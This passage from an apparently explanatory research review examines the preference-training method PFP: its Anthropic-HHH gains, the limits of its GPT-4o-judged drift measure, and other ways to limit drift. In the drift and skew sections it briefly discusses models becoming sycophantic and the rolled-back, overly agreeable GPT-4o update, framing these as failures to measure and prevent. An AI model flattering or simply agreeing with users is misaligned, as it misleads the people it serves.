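The largest gains were on Anthropic-HHH, a benchmark of response pairs in which people have marked the more helpful, honest or harmless answer. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy as how often the policy's implicit reward favoured the marked answer. During PFP training, accuracy rose from 47% to 73% for harmlessness and from 63% to 81% for honesty, while it fell clearly for both baselines. PFP averaged 73.7% across the benchmark, compared with 43.7% for SPA.

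SPA's score is below the 50% expected from guessing. The reference policy for this test was the initial DPO model, so the implicit reward reflects only what changed during the online rounds. Those rounds apparently shifted SPA towards the answers that people had rejected. SPA's growing preference for longer answers could be one cause if the harmful or dishonest answers in the benchmark tend to be longer, but the experiments don't test this.

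PFP's improvement may have little to do with preserving proportions, in which case random features would have had much the same effect. One of PFP's five dimensions is harmlessness, and all five of its options are virtues, so every system prompt is likely to include an instruction to be careful in some way. Both published system prompts for the "format, formal, accuracy, basic, depth" example include an instruction to give harmless information, even though the selected harmlessness feature was accuracy.

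The results for the altered versions fit this explanation. PFP still scored 62.2% on Anthropic-HHH with the rising temperature and 68.7% with the longer scaling, both far above SPA, even though each change pushed its AlpacaEval win rate below SPA's. Kim and colleagues don't report Anthropic-HHH scores for random features, which would settle the question. A simple control would be to run SPA with one fixed system prompt that asks for accurate, harmless and concise answers.

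The improvement is still just as useful to a developer, but they might get most of it without inferring any features from the labels. The test also covers only how the model ranks existing answers, so it doesn't show that the model writes safer ones.

### What the drift measure can detect

Kim and colleagues measured drift by having GPT-4o read each response to the AlpacaEval prompts and pick its most prominent option in each dimension. They then compared each option's share $P_{t,j}$ after round $t$ with its share $P_{0,j}$ in the initial DPO model's responses:

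$$D=\sum_j P_{0,j}\log\frac{P_{0,j}}{P_{t,j}}.$$

This is zero if the shares haven't changed. If depth grew from 65% to 80% and the other options shrank in proportion, it would be about 0.06. By this measure, PFP's responses changed little, unlike those from SPA and Iterative DPO.

GPT-4o inferred the features, wrote the system prompts from them, and also judges the responses. If it equates formality with avoiding contractions, it will write system prompts that encourage this and later count the resulting responses as formal, though annotators may have meant something quite different. The measure is therefore better evidence that the model follows GPT-4o's instructions than that it preserves what the annotators liked. Human readers could check some of the responses, and a program could count headings and lists to see whether formatting changed.

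A model can also have a low $D$ and still give prompts the wrong features. For example, a model that wrote at length about the capital of France and answered requests for essays in one line could have the same overall shares as a model that matched length to the prompt. The measure also doesn't cover features outside the list. Agreement with the user isn't one of the 25 options, so a model could become much more sycophantic without any change in $D$. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that PFP depends on its predefined features and can't remove every bias.

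There is also some evidence that requesting the right mix of features isn't enough to preserve it. The versions with one and two system prompts per pair used the same classifier and scaling, so they requested features in the same proportions, but responses drifted considerably more with one system prompt. The wording of the prompts or the variety of the pairs must therefore also affect drift.

### A preserved skew is still a skew

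Even if PFP worked perfectly, it would preserve the preferences in the seed data, including any mistaken ones. Suppose annotators choose a deep answer 65% of the time but would do so only 45% of the time if padding didn't impress them. Ordinary online training might push the share to 85%. PFP would hold it at 65%, preventing 20 points of further drift but leaving the original 20-point error. With the GPT-4o update that was rolled back, PFP could at most have kept the model as agreeable as it was before training, and only if agreement was one of the listed features.

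The same scaling could correct a distribution if the developer changed the target. In the example with four prompts, lowering the target for depth from 50% to 40% means multiplying the odds by about 0.19 instead of 0.30, which gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.43, 0.31 and 0.22. The developer would need more than the votes to justify choosing 40%.

A new target would also correct only part of the process, because it changes which features the system prompts request but not how the implicit reward ranks two responses that follow the same request. If the seed labels favour the more padded of two equally deep answers, the implicit reward will too, so the developer would also have to correct the labels or the reward.

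The distinction between preserving and correcting also matters when interpreting inferred features. PFP's target is the share of choices that GPT-4o attributed to each option, not a win rate. A feature that appears in nearly every pair but barely affects choices could have a large share because GPT-4o had to pick something. Holding that share constant would then preserve a tendency in GPT-4o's labeling rather than any annotator's preference.

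### Limiting drift without conditioning

Other methods try to slow drift without telling the model what kind of response to write. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) changes the reward model that labels the new pairs. In its examples, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 wrote longer answers with more bold text and paragraphs after DPO with labels from an uncorrected reward model. With the corrected one, the number of paragraphs went from five to six for Gemma 2 and stayed the same for Llama 3. These are individual examples, so they don't measure the size of the effect. The approach addresses bias in the reward model, which PFP does not, and a developer could in principle combine the two.

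*TPMM-DPO* (2026) proposes merging models between rounds, arguing that updates can keep moving in a biased direction once the reference model is no longer a reliable anchor. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examines how common such drift is. When a model was repeatedly trained on its own responses with supervised fine-tuning, its traits usually stayed the same or faded. In the few cases where a trait grew stronger, the growth came with a loss of coherence and mostly disappeared with a different random seed.

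Repeated DPO was the partial exception, because traits grew while a language model judge still rated the responses as coherent, although the sentences became shorter. The paper suggests alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset, because the KL penalty may not stop slow changes in general behaviour. This remains a proposal, but unlike PFP, it doesn't require the developer to list features. It could in principle limit sycophancy or any other trait that nobody thought to name, as long as the curated responses don't show it.
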